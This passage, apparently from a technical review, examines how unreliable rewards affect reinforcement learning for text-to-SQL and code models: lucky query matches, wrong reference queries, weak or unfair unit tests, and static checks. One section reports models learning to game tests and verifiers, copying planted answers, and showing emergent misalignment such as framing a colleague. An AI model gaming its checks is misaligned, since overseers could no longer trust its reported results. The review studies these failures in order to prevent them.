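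Even here, the model trained with the strict reward scored 6.3% on the retail test, against 7.1% for the one trained with the single-database reward, and both scored below the starting model. Withholding reward from lucky queries avoids reinforcing wrong SQL, but the policy still needs some correct rollouts to learn from. On Spider, the strict-reward model scored 2.1 points higher than the single-database one. Each reward had only one run on the hard prompts, so these differences could easily change with another seed.

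A policy also doesn't necessarily learn a hack that the reward allows. In a further experiment, the researchers added a table called saved_reports to each database, containing the answers to half of the questions. They first trained the model to copy from this table occasionally, after which it copied in 16.9% of test samples. Reinforcement learning with the single-database reward cut this to 2.1%, nearly as low as the 1.5% under the strict reward. Rollouts that copied from the table had earned an average reward of 0.65, while the others had earned 0.88. The incentive to copy would have been stronger on questions that the policy couldn't answer without copying.

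### Lucky matches in stronger systems

The retail databases were artificial, but lucky matches also occur in the output of established systems. Rai and colleagues regraded the answers of eight published systems on Spider. Between 8.1% and 14.9% of the answers that matched the reference on the original database failed on at least one altered version of it. The researchers treat these figures as upper limits because some failures come from ties or ambiguous reference queries.

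Zhu and Choi (2026) report a much higher figure in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, the technical report on the ReViSQL models. During a pilot run with Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, they checked every rewarded query with VeriEQL, which searches for a database on which two queries return different results. It found such a database for an average of 32.8% of rewarded queries, and the share did not fall over 300 training steps. One question asked how much a customer spent on book orders on average. The model's query averaged the prices of individual books, which gave the right answer only because each of this customer's orders contained a single book.

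Thinking Machines concludes that nearly one reward in three reinforced a wrong query. That probably overstates the problem, because VeriEQL can reject a query because of data that would never occur. For example, the shop's two correct filters, `status <> 'X'` and `status IN ('S', 'P')`, give different results if an order has the code Z, so VeriEQL would report that they are not equivalent unless the schema rules out other codes. VeriEQL can also miss errors, because it checks only databases with up to two rows per table and can't decide some queries. The true share of lucky matches could be well below a third, but it was unlikely to be negligible.

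### Testing the question before training

Before training begins, developers can also look for questions where a wrong query could return the right result by luck. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSQL*, do this with mutation tests. Their software generates a reference query, runs it on a database, and then makes small changes to the query, called mutations. If a mutated query returns the same result, comparing results on that database won't catch that mistake.

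For the shop's question, one mutation would replace 'X' with 'cancelled'. On the original table, the result changes from 3 to 4, so the question passes. With order 3 deleted, the result stays at 3 and the question fails. A developer could then drop the question or add rows to the database. Like hidden copies, mutation tests catch only the mistakes someone thought to include, but they run once per question instead of once per rollout.

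*HarnessSQL* shows two of its generated tasks. One is to calculate August 2017 ticket revenue by aircraft model, and the other is to measure how completely one table of events covers another. Each task had five mutations that changed the result. After training on such tasks, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the SQLite questions in Spider 2.0, a harder successor to Spider, rose from 15.5% to 45.2%. But Yang and colleagues did not train a model without the mutation tests, so it's unclear how much the tests contributed. The training also taught the model to explore a database over many turns, which may account for most of the gain.

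### Correct but wasteful queries

A query can also have a flaw that doesn't affect its result on any database. Suppose that the shop has a customers table with exactly one row for each customer who appears in the orders table. This query joins the two tables for no reason:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT o.customer_id)
FROM orders o JOIN customers c ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
WHERE o.status <> 'X';
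```

The query returns 3, which is correct, but the join makes it slower and could cause it to break if someone renames a column in the customers table.

Nair and colleagues explain when a reward can discourage this kind of flaw. For a reward R and an error type e, they define reward error sensitivity as

```
RES(R, e) = | average reward with e − average reward without e |
```

Under their Reward Blindness theorem, if this difference is zero and training subtracts the average reward from each score, queries with the error and queries without it both have an average advantage of zero. This is because the two kinds of query have the same average reward, which is also the average over all queries, so subtracting it leaves zero for both. Training then does not systematically make the error rarer. The error can still become more or less common by chance, or because it often occurs alongside something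 that does affect the reward.

An unnecessary join meets this condition under an execution reward if it never changes the result and queries with it are otherwise correct as often as queries without it. In the simulation described earlier, such joins stayed at 20% of queries after 2,000 steps. Nair and colleagues also simulated joins that changed the result 30% of the time. Execution reward reduced these from 20% to 5.4% of queries by step 500. A reward that also directly penalized join and filter errors reduced them to 2.1%, or to 3.3% when its error detectors were unreliable. Execution reward therefore reduces errors that sometimes change the result, but more slowly than a reward that also penalizes them directly.

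The theorem covers both wasteful and lucky queries, since either can earn the same reward as a good query, but they need different remedies. A lucky query is wrong, and running it on a database with different rows can expose the error. A wasteful query returns the right result on every valid database, so more databases don't help. The reward is correct if only the answer matters, but a developer who also cares about speed has to measure speed separately.

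It takes care to distinguish a wasteful query from one that is right only by luck. In an example from Nair and colleagues, the question asks how many female students are enrolled, and the policy joins the students table to two tables it doesn't need, enrollment and courses. They call the join redundant because the policy's query and the reference query return the same count. But if a student takes two courses, the join produces two rows for her. A query that used a plain count would then count her twice, so its match with the reference would be luck.

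To detect errors that don't show up in the result, Nair and colleagues suggest adding checks from SQLENS, an earlier system for finding mistakes in generated SQL. Nine of its checks use only the database, and five use an LLM.

| Checks | Time per query | Semantic errors detected |
|---|---|---|
| Nine database checks | about 30 ms | 45.5–59.6% |
| Five LLM checks | about 500 ms | 19.2–29.6% |
| All 14 | about 530 ms | 64.7–89.2% |

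For a training run with 400,000 reward calculations, the estimated computing time is 5.5 hours for execution alone, 8.9 hours with the database checks, and 64 hours with all 14 checks. The database checks are the better place to start, since they find about twice as many errors as the LLM checks in a fraction of the time. But the LLM checks find errors that the others miss, so a developer might run them on a sample.

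These detection rates come from four systems built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a newer LLM might find more. The checks also flag some correct queries. Only 38% of the queries flagged by the least precise check were wrong. They also miss some mistakes. One check looks for filter conditions that match no rows, such as `gender = 'Female'` in a table that stores `F`, so it would miss the shop's `status <> 'cancelled'`, which matches every row. Nair and colleagues have not yet trained a language model with any of these checks in the reward.

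### When the reference query is wrong

Hidden copies, equivalence checks and mutation tests all depend on the reference query being right. If it's wrong, running it on more databases only produces more wrong answers to compare against. A reference query with faulty logic gives the same wrong answer every time, unlike diicell's unsorted reference queries, which sometimes returned different rows from one run to the next.

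Suppose the shop's reference query had filtered on 'cancelled', so that the expected answer is 4. The policy writes the same eight queries, two correct and six wrong, and four of the wrong ones also return 4. Those four now get a reward of 1, and the other four, including both correct queries, get 0. The advantages are therefore +1 and −1, and the advantage of each correct query falls from +1.73 to −1. The true-accept rate t is 0 and the false-accept rate f is 4/6, so t − f is −0.67 and training makes the policy worse at this question.

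The harm depends on whether the policy can reproduce the mistake. If none of the eight queries returned 4, they would all score zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group. A mistake that models make easily, such as leaving out DISTINCT, does more harm than a strange one that no rollout repeats.

Zhu and Choi found that such errors are very common in BIRD's training set. They checked about 2,500 randomly chosen examples. OpenAI's o3 model reviewed each example first and could run up to 30 queries on the database. A human expert then examined the example before reading o3's report, and proposed corrections. A second expert checked it independently, and further experts settled any disagreements. Finally, software confirmed that each corrected query returned at least one row and gave a different result from the original.

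| Problem | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Reference query wrong | 52.1% |
| Question flawed | 26.2% |
| Expert hint wrong | 18.2% |
| Question unanswerable from the database | 1.5% |
| Any error | 61.1% |

One question was how many male users had posted a tweet with over 1,000 likes. The reference query selected tweets with more than 10 likes and counted a man once for every such tweet. Another query was meant to find the movies with the most ratings but returned only one, even if several tied for first. A third calculated the range of basketball players' body mass index without excluding players whose height or weight was missing.

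The 52.1% may slightly overstate the share of queries that were wrong for the original question. If a question had no matching rows, the experts changed its filter so the answer wouldn't be empty. For questions that asked for any two items from a longer list, they rewrote the reference query to return the whole list and accepted any two items from it. These changes make the data better for training, but they don't always correct a mistake. They would change the overall conclusion only if they made up a large share of the corrections.

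o3 was usually right when it reported an error, with a precision of 90.6%, but it found only 24.5% of the errors. In an audit of BIRD's test questions, Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, used a similar o3 reviewer, which found 85.7% of the errors that experts at the company Arcwise had already listed. The two audits measured the reviewer against different lists of errors, so the figures are hard to compare. The lower one is a warning against relying on an LLM alone to clean a training set, even when it can query the database.

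*DualSQL* used a less expensive method to find bad references. It examined 466 training questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed to answer in all 32 attempts, and corrected 384 annotation errors, even though BIRD's training set had already been officially revised. Because this method only finds references that no attempt matches, it misses the more harmful errors, where models readily make the same mistake as the annotator.

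### What clean references change

The best-controlled evidence comes from *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, which used two versions of the same 600 BIRD questions, one with the original annotations and one with expert corrections to 372 of them. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the original version gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy on a corrected test set. An algorithm designed to compensate for wrong rewards didn't consistently improve on plain GRPO. It assumes that errors occur at random, whereas annotation errors depend on the question.

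Zhu and Choi ran a larger comparison with Kimi-K2.6. They trained it separately on their corrected examples, called BIRD-Platinum, and on BIRD's original training set, which is 3.8 times as large. They tested on two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev, a set of 498 questions. One version corrects the reference queries but keeps the original questions and hints, including the flawed ones, and the other corrects everything. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the differences that Zhu and Choi report.

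| Training | References corrected | Everything corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 81.3% | about 85% |
| Original BIRD data, adjusted reward | about 74.3% | about 80% |
| Clean data, plain execution reward | 88.55% | about 90% |
| Clean data, adjusted reward | 91.37% | 93.8% |

The model performed worse after training on the original data than it had before training. It also learned the annotators' habits. In a separate test, a model trained on the uncorrected data used DISTINCT correctly in only 5 of 30 problems that needed it.

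This seems to contradict the text-to-SQL studies described earlier, in which training with execution rewards on BIRD improved almost every model. Those models were mostly smaller and started from lower scores, so they had more to gain from the correct half of the data. The earlier studies also used a different test, BIRD's development set with its original reference queries. Jin and Zhu found annotation errors in 52.8% of the Mini-Dev questions, which come from that set. A model that learns to leave out DISTINCT where the annotators did would gain points on the original test and lose them on a corrected one. Some of the reported improvement may therefore have come from learning BIRD's mistakes, although none of these studies measured how much.

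Errors in the test set also affect comparisons between systems. Jin and Zhu corrected 100 questions from the development set and retested 16 systems. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first, and others moved by up to nine places. Before correction, rankings on the same 100 questions closely matched those on the full set, with a correlation of 0.85, so the small sample doesn't explain these changes. After correction, the correlation fell to 0.32. A lead of one or two points on the original BIRD questions is therefore weak evidence that one reward is better than another.

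Zhu and Choi's comparison has a related weakness. Largely the same researchers corrected both the training set and the final test set, so a model trained on their data may have learned their preferences about ties, duplicates and missing values. Results on Spider 2.0, which doesn't come from BIRD, suggest that these preferences don't explain the whole gain. Another model, Qwen3-235B, scored 11.8 points higher on the SQLite questions and 14.0 points higher on the Snowflake questions when trained on the clean data rather than the original. However, Jin and Zhu found errors in 62.8% of the Snowflake examples they could check.

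### What the adjusted reward adds

Zhu and Choi lowered the execution reward from 1 to 0.8 for queries whose results match the reference query's on the test database, but for which VeriEQL finds another database where the two queries return different results. The policy must also restate each of BIRD's hints as a requirement for the query and check the final query against each hint before answering, or it loses up to 0.2.

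The first change does little while the policy still gets many queries wrong. Suppose a group has two correct queries with a reward of 1, two lucky ones with 0.8, and four wrong ones with 0. With GRPO's scaling, their advantages are +1.21, +0.77 and −0.99, so training still reinforces the lucky queries. If the group instead has four correct queries and four lucky ones, the advantages are +1 and −1, so training discourages the lucky ones. The penalty therefore has the most effect once nearly every query matches the reference, and Kimi-K2.6 was already accurate before training. A larger penalty would take effect earlier, but it would also penalize correct queries more heavily when VeriEQL rejects them because of impossible data.

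The second change addresses ignored hints, which a query's result may not reveal. For a question about sodium-free recipes, BIRD's hint defined sodium-free as a sodium value of 0, but the policy used values below 5. Both conditions give the same result on a database with no recipes whose sodium values fall between 0 and 5. In a pilot test, ignored hints caused 8 of 33 failures before the change and 1 of 23 afterward. The penalty software checks only that the policy has written the required text, not that the text is right. A policy could write the text and then ignore it, but these results suggest that it mostly didn't.

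Together, the changes raised accuracy by 2.8 points on the first test set, or 14 of 498 questions, and by 3.8 points on the second. Clean data had raised it by 7.2 and 5.0 points over the untrained model. Zhu and Choi did not report how much each reward change contributed. The plain version's prompt also lacked the instructions about hints, so the prompt may account for part of the gain.

### The human mark

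With a single query per question, the final model scored 91.37% on the test set that keeps the original questions, at $0.035 per question. With the vote over 16 queries described earlier, it averaged 92.97% over five repetitions.

The model scored 92.97% (95% interval 90.4% to 94.9%), so it matched the human mark of 92.96% but did not clearly beat it. On the fully corrected set, it scored 93.8% with one query and 94.2% with 16. The share of faulty references behind the human score is unknown because BIRD's own test set is not public.

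Zhu and Choi also examined the 64 cases in which the model's most common wrong answer differed from the corrected reference. They attributed 44 of them to ambiguous questions. "Fresno schools", for example, could mean schools in the city of Fresno or in Fresno County, and the model used the city while the reference used the county. The other 20 were real mistakes, and 12 of those came from missing a fact about the tables or their values. In one case, the model did not exclude rows for school districts from a list of schools. An execution reward would have marked a reasonable query as wrong for the ambiguous questions, and no change to the database would have fixed that.

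## When unit tests reward code that does not work

A text-to-SQL reward can compare two result tables, but most programs have to work on many inputs. Developers usually reward them with unit tests, each of which gives the program an input and checks what it does. The tests cover only some inputs, so a program can pass them all and earn full reward even if it fails on others.

### From test results to a reward

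When the policy submits a program, software runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can't damage anything else. The test inputs are hidden from the policy, which could otherwise write a program that works only on them. The software usually compares each output with a stored answer as plain text, which can fail correct programs when a problem has several right outputs, such as a list in any order. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) needed a special comparison function for 25.4% of the competitive programming problems in their dataset. A time limit stops programs that never finish and fails those whose method is too slow. CodeRL (2022) was an early system that trained a language model on the results of such tests.

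All-or-nothing credit gives 1 to a program that passes every test and 0 to any other. Fractional credit, which Plesner et al. use in their experiments, gives the share of tests passed. If a problem has a yes-or-no answer and the answer is yes in five of ten tests, a program that always prints "yes" earns 0.5 under fractional credit and 0 under all-or-nothing credit. If that program is the best in its group, training with fractional credit makes the model more likely to write it again. If the answer is yes in all ten tests, the program earns full reward under both rules. He et al. guard against this by generating inputs separately for each possible answer.

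For repairs to existing software, the policy receives a code repository and an issue (a written bug report or change request). The hidden tests come from the developers' fix. Some failed before that fix and must pass after the policy's repair, while others already passed and must keep passing.

### Tests that miss the difficult inputs

He et al. describe a problem that asks for the total distance from every node of a tree to its root. A simple program walks from each node to the root one step at a time. On a random tree with 100,000 nodes, the paths are short and the program needs roughly a million steps. If the same nodes form a single long chain, the program needs about five billion steps and runs out of time. Random tests would almost never contain such a chain, so the slow program would pass them.

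HARDTESTGEN uses an LLM to write programs that generate test inputs, including some designed to break common flawed solutions. Up to eight human-written solutions then compute the answers, and the method keeps a test only when solutions agree. The researchers compared the resulting tests with those of two existing datasets, using official verdicts from programming contests as the standard. These figures are for programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

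| Tests | Accepted programs that are correct | The same, hardest problems | Correct programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0% | 17.8% | 79.0% |
| CodeContests | 51.6% | 10.8% | 86.0% |
| HARDTESTGEN | 79.2% | 55.9% | 91.7% |

They also trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on the same 5,000 or so problems, once with TACO's tests and once with their own. On 105 new problems, the untrained model solved 38.5% at the first attempt. Training with TACO's tests lowered this to 37.0%, and training with the new tests raised it to 39.4%. Given ten attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 56.2%, the model trained with TACO's tests 57.1%, and the model trained with the new tests 64.8%. The gap between the two trained models at ten attempts is eight problems, and each model comes from a single training run. The new tests also reject fewer correct programs, so the gain may not come only from catching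 more wrong ones.

Better tests made almost no difference to accuracy in the MBPP experiment described earlier. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* gives some reasons. Its author checked all 2,821 programs from the main model that had been counted as falsely accepted and found that only 48% were wrong. Many of the others were acceptable programs that had failed the stronger tests for reasons such as invalid inputs or time limits. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes, and doubling the length of training did not make those mistakes more common. MBPP's problems are also short and fairly easy, so correct programs earned much of the reward, whereas most rewarded programs on TACO's hardest problems are wrong.

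False accepts were also concentrated in a few problems. Fixing the tests for 18 of the 250 training problems would have removed about half of the false accepts. A developer can find such problems before training by sampling 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and running them on stronger tests. In the experiment, this check predicted where false accepts later occurred, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

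### Tests that reject correct repairs

Tests for repairs to real software often have the opposite fault and reject reasonable fixes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built from GitHub issues. Two LLMs looked for tests that demanded something the issue didn't mention. They then wrote alternative fixes that followed the issue, and software ran the tests on those fixes. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected a reasonable fix.

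One issue asked for a warning about an outdated feature without specifying the wording, but the hidden test required the developers' exact sentence. All eight rollouts in one group added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the sentence passed. Four of the other six failed only this test. The two that passed therefore received an advantage of +1.73 and the other six received −0.58, so training mainly reinforced the developers' wording.

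False accepts were common too. Of 1,854 different patches (sets of code changes) that passed, the audit counted 26.1% as wrong, meaning that both LLMs judged the patch wrong and a script showed that it had broken something that worked before. Two researchers checked 15 of these patches without seeing the verdicts. One judged 10 wrong and the other 12, so the rate may be somewhat too high. But the audit also missed patches that fixed only part of the problem.

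Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on different versions of the data, with 512 tasks and three random seeds for each version. They tested the models on two sets of repair tasks from other repositories.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, without tasks the model never solved | 61.3% | 51.4% |
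| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with extra tests against wrong patches | 62.6% | 57.3% |

The audited set left out tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes, except for some where the researchers had added the missing requirement to the issue. Training on the audited set gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher than training on the original tasks.

Dropping the tasks that the model never solved is a common alternative that takes less work, but it brought no such gain. The filter removed many bad tests, since 74% of the never-solved tasks had a test that rejected correct fixes. But those tasks had little effect on training because their rollouts usually all scored zero. The flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved stayed in the data and supplied about a fifth of the groups with unequal rewards.

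The extra tests caught only a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample and had no clear effect on the scores. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so a model that wrote fewer wrong patches might not score higher. The experiment therefore gives better evidence for removing false rejects than for removing false accepts.

Other collections seem to contain fewer wrong patches. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined patches that had passed their tests and that developers had then used or released as training examples. On inputs described in the issue, 19.4% of 873 patches from the SWE-smith collection behaved differently from the reference fix. An LLM reviewer judged most of these differences harmless, leaving 6.9% of the patches as wrong fixes. The corresponding figures were 5.4% for R2E-Gym and 2.3% for Open-SWE-Traces. The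 patches came from different models and tasks than those in the SWE-Gym audit, and Rajan also used different rules for counting a patch as wrong.

### Tests that a policy learns to game

Most of the wrong programs described so far were ordinary attempts with a bug, but a policy can also learn to pass the tests without attempting the task. Rajan measured how often this is possible by asking models to pass the tests this way on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of them and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. Both had seen part of the correct fix. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0%. Tests that are good enough for one policy may therefore be too weak for a more capable one.

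*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) showed how a weak check can teach this behavior. Its tasks ask for a logical rule that explains a set of labeled examples. The weak checker tests only whether the output labels those examples correctly, which is possible without finding a rule. The strict checker also tries the output on a copy of the task with the objects renamed, much as running a query on a changed database can show that it was right only by luck. The researchers trained two copies of the same model, one with each checker. The gap between the two checkers' scores stayed near zero for the copy trained with the strict checker, but for the other copy it appeared midway through training and kept growing.

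They also found such shortcuts in released models, and these were more common on harder tasks and with more computation. GPT-5-mini produced none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 produced none. Those models differ from GPT-5-mini in many ways besides their training rewards, so the experiment with two checkers is better evidence of the cause.

Gaming tests may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) reported that models that learned to game their coding tests were also misaligned on unrelated evaluations, for example by acting against people's interests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained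 the models on programming problems whose tests had deliberate loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them, all four models still learned to use them in most runs. When the loopholes were described only in earlier training documents, both Olmo models learned to use them, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The wider misalignment was much less consistent. In the four Olmo runs that followed training on documents, the overall misalignment score ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of the increase came from one evaluation, in which a model could frame a colleague. In two of the four models, the documents alone had raised the score before reinforcement learning began, which Anthropic had not found with its model. Test gaming can therefore occur alongside broader misbehavior, but how much seems to depend on the model and its earlier training.

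*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts of false accepts. In one, reinforcement learning tolerates them, and any gaming comes from the original model. In the other, training amplifies gaming. The experiments here may be compatible if amplification depends on whether one trick works on many tasks. In the MBPP experiment, the problem with the most lasting false accepts had 55 truly wrong programs, all different, so there was no single trick to reinforce. In Helff and colleagues' tasks, the same shortcut worked repeatedly.

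### A model that writes the tests

An LLM can also write tests for other software to run. Each test specifies an input and the output a correct program should give, so it contains more information than a verdict. Running the test shows what the program really does, which judges often get wrong. The model still has to predict the right output, but for a small input that is often much easier than solving the whole problem. Developers can also check a test by running it on a known correct program before using it, which they can't do with a verdict of "incorrect".

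Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trained one model to write both solutions and tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 of each, and software runs every solution on every test. The results form a matrix, as in this smaller constructed example:

| Solution | Test 1 (right) | Test 2 (right but easy) | Test 3 (wrong) | Tests passed |
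|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | pass | pass | fail | 2 |
| B, correct | pass | pass | fail | 2 |
| C, wrong | fail | pass | pass | 2 |
| D, wrong | fail | pass | fail | 1 |

The expected output in test 3 is wrong, and solution C happens to produce it. If the reward is the number of generated tests passed, C gets the same reward as the correct solutions, and GRPO gives all three an advantage of +0.58. All-or-nothing credit would be no better here, because every solution fails at least one test and scores zero. Unlike a judge's wrong verdict, which affects one rollout, a wrong test affects every rollout in the group.

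Wang and colleagues avoid this during training by rewarding each solution for the number of the dataset's own tests it passes. Their method requires these trusted tests but no correct programs. A solution counts as correct if it passes all the trusted tests. A generated test that every correct solution passes earns one point for each wrong solution that fails it, so a test that every program passes earns nothing. A test that at least one correct solution fails loses one point for each wrong solution that passes it. In the example, test 1 earns 2, test 2 earns 0 and test 3 earns −1.

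The aim is to raise what the paper calls reward precision, the probability that a correct solution passes more generated tests than a wrong one. To analyze it, let a be the share of generated tests that are right, w the probability that a wrong solution passes a right test, and z the probability that it passes a wrong test. A correct solution passes every right test and fails every wrong one, so

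```
correct solution's chance of passing a test = a
wrong solution's chance of passing a test   = a·w + (1 − a)·z
difference μ = a·(1 − w) − (1 − a)·z
```

This difference μ plays the same role as the gap t − f for a single grader. If the tests' errors are independent and μ is positive, reward precision approaches 1 as the number of tests grows. After training, one of the models had w = 36.5% and z = 9.1%. At those rates, μ is positive as long as more than about 13% of the tests are right, because wrong programs and wrong tests rarely agree on the same wrong output. They agree far more often when the only possible outputs are yes and no. A program that guesses between them has w = z = 50%, so μ is positive only if more than half of the tests are right.

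Independence is a strong assumption when one model writes both the solutions and the tests. The model can build the same misunderstanding into both, as with the invented databases described earlier. A wrong program then passes every test, and adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

On contest problems, the method raised the share of generated tests that were correct by an average of 37.8 percentage points across five benchmarks and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points for a single solution and by 9.0 points when generated tests were used to pick the best of 16 solutions. Wang and colleagues also used tests written by a trained 4B model as the only reward for another model. That model improved about as much as it did with the dataset's own tests, although the 4B model had learned to write tests with the help of trusted ones.

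Tests for large repositories are harder to write. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 for new tests that would catch particular wrong patches, and 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result failed on the correct fix. Running each test on the correct fix first screens these out, but it does not remove tests that are too weak. An LLM judge did not reliably find the weak ones. Among tests that passed the screening, software could check 42 of the judge's claims that a test would catch a wrong patch, and only 26 were true.

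Tests can also help a judge that is weaker than the policy. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026), Claude Opus 5 proposed tests to help Claude Sonnet 5, which could not see the code, decide which of two programs was better. A plain request produced nearly 14 tests on average. The researchers then told Opus that it would score better with fewer tests, but would lose points if a second model could change the judge's decision by adding more. With these instructions, Opus proposed fewer tests and Sonnet decided more accurately than with ordinary requests for short, relevant sets.

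### Reviewing code that has passed

Since tests make so many mistakes, one option is to have an LLM review the code that passes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tried this, without running the code, on programs that had passed MBPP's tests but were in fact wrong. When the programs came from models with 1.0 to 1.5 billion parameters, GPT-5.6 scored a correct program above a wrong one about 96% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 89% of the time. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed its own programs that had wrongly passed, its figure fell to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. MiMo-v2.5-Pro, another strong model, did about equally badly on them, so the drop was probably mainly because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot, not because DeepSeek favored its own work.

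Blatant gaming may be easier to recognize than an ordinary bug. The same paper cites EvilGenie, a benchmark in which LLM judges detected unambiguous cases well. But a reviewer also raises false alarms, which matter more when wrong patches are rare. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of wrong patches and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. If 6.9% of passing patches are wrong, as Rajan estimated for SWE-smith, 57% of the reviewer's flags are correct. If only 0.9% of passing patches are wrong, 14% of the flags are correct, and withholding rewards from flagged patches would mostly punish correct work.

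Rajan's audit of DeepSWE, a benchmark of software tasks, comes close to the second case. Of 1,344 patches that had passed the tests, 542 behaved differently from the reference on a stated requirement. Two LLM reviewers agreed that 47 of these were wrong. A stricter LLM review confirmed that 12 of the 47 were wrong (0.9% of all the patches), and judged 20 harmless and 15 unclear. No person checked the verdicts, so the true number of false alarms is unknown. But the reviewers disagreed about many patches even after seeing evidence from execution.

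LLMs are more convincing as reviewers of the tests themselves. In the SWE-Gym audit, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task's tests and judged whether the tests would reject a correct fix. Their answers before any alternative fixes were run matched the audit's final verdict on 91% and 95% of the tasks, respectively. The final verdicts were partly based on the same models' judgments, so the agreement is not fully independent. But the review happens once per task, before training, so the policy can't learn to influence it.

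The faults of unit tests are therefore not a good reason to replace them with a judge. A judge may notice a missing requirement or an unfair test, but it is least reliable on the subtle mistakes of a strong policy. A judge's criticism is most useful when it leads to a new test. An LLM tried to write tests for 324 SWE-smith patches that Rajan's reviewers had called wrong, and for 290 of them it produced a test that the correct fix passed and the patch failed. For the other 34, the verdict still depends on the reviewers' reading of how the patch differs from the reference.

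## Static checks, trained reward models and judges limited by execution

Running code is not always practical. It can double the length of a training run, and on hard tasks every attempt may fail and get the same reward of zero. Some requests, such as a question that the database can't answer, have no correct result to compare with. Developers have therefore looked for faster checks, and for ways to use a judge while limiting the harm it can do.

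### Five rewards on four models

A static check examines a program without running it. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, compared such checks with execution by training four models with GRPO on 1,438 hard Python problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Seed-Coder-8B write code from left to right, as most language models do. DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder are diffusion models, which start from a fully masked answer and fill it in over many steps. Each model trained separately on five rewards:

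- Format: 1 if software can extract any code from the answer.
- Syntax: 1 if the code parses.
- Static checking: the code's score from Pylint, divided by 10.
- Similarity: how closely the code's words and structure resemble a reference solution.
- Execution: the share of tests passed.

Pylint is a tool that checks code for likely errors, such as undefined names and unreachable code, and for untidy style. By default, its score is 10 minus 10 times the number of problems it reports per statement, with each error counting as five problems. A correct program of ten statements scores 8 if its only faults are that it lacks the two descriptions Pylint checks for, one for the file and one for the function. A wrong program with both descriptions scores 10 if Pylint reports no other problems.

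The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved before training, after training on static checking, and after training on execution, in that order. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add tests to the original HumanEval and MBPP problems, and LiveCodeBench has more recent problems.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 88.4 / 85.4 / 91.5 | 84.1 / 78.7 / 85.4 | 82.5 / 86.2 / 85.2 | 70.9 / 69.8 / 72.0 | 29.7 / 30.0 / 29.1 |
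| Seed-Coder | 84.8 / 85.4 / 84.8 | 78.7 / 79.3 / 79.9 | 85.2 / 86.8 / 86.2 | 71.2 / 70.9 / 70.9 | 33.4 / 33.7 / 33.6 |
| DiffuCoder | 65.2 / 67.7 / 59.1 | 61.6 / 61.0 / 54.9 | 70.1 / 72.5 / 72.0 | 59.0 / 60.8 / 62.7 | 13.4 / 15.5 / 12.3 |
| Dream-Coder | 70.1 / 73.8 / 68.3 | 64.6 / 68.9 / 64.0 | 76.5 / 78.6 / 78.0 | 65.6 / 66.7 / 66.9 | 17.4 / 18.9 / 19.9 |

Execution helped Qwen2.5-Coder most. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that static checking outperformed it on the other three models and is the more reliable default. That conclusion is too strong for Seed-Coder, where the two rewards never differ by more than 0.6 points (one problem on HumanEval, two on MBPP) and execution is ahead on HumanEval+. The evidence for static checking is stronger on the diffusion models, where it leads by 14 and 9 problems on HumanEval, but execution still leads on MBPP+ for both models and on LiveCodeBench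 for Dream-Coder.

Every run used the same random seed, and other results in the study suggest that chance could move scores by several problems. Qwen2.5-Coder solved five more HumanEval problems after training with the execution reward. It also reached 91.5% after training on easy problems with only the format reward, which does not measure whether the code works. Training on the hard problems with both rewards gave 86.6%, below the untrained model's score.

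Execution roughly doubled the training time of the two left-to-right models compared with the format and syntax rewards. Static checking took about as long as those simple rewards, which explains the reported time saving of up to 50%. Running the tests accounted for only part of the extra time, because the reward also changed how much the models wrote. The similarity reward was among the fastest because it compared programs with short reference solutions, which led the models to write shorter answers. The diffusion models always take 256 steps to write an answer, and execution made little difference to their training time.

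Static checking therefore saved time on one pair of models and clearly improved accuracy on the other. Seed-Coder came closest to showing both benefits, with equal accuracy in half the time, but neither reward improved it by more than 1.6 points on any benchmark.

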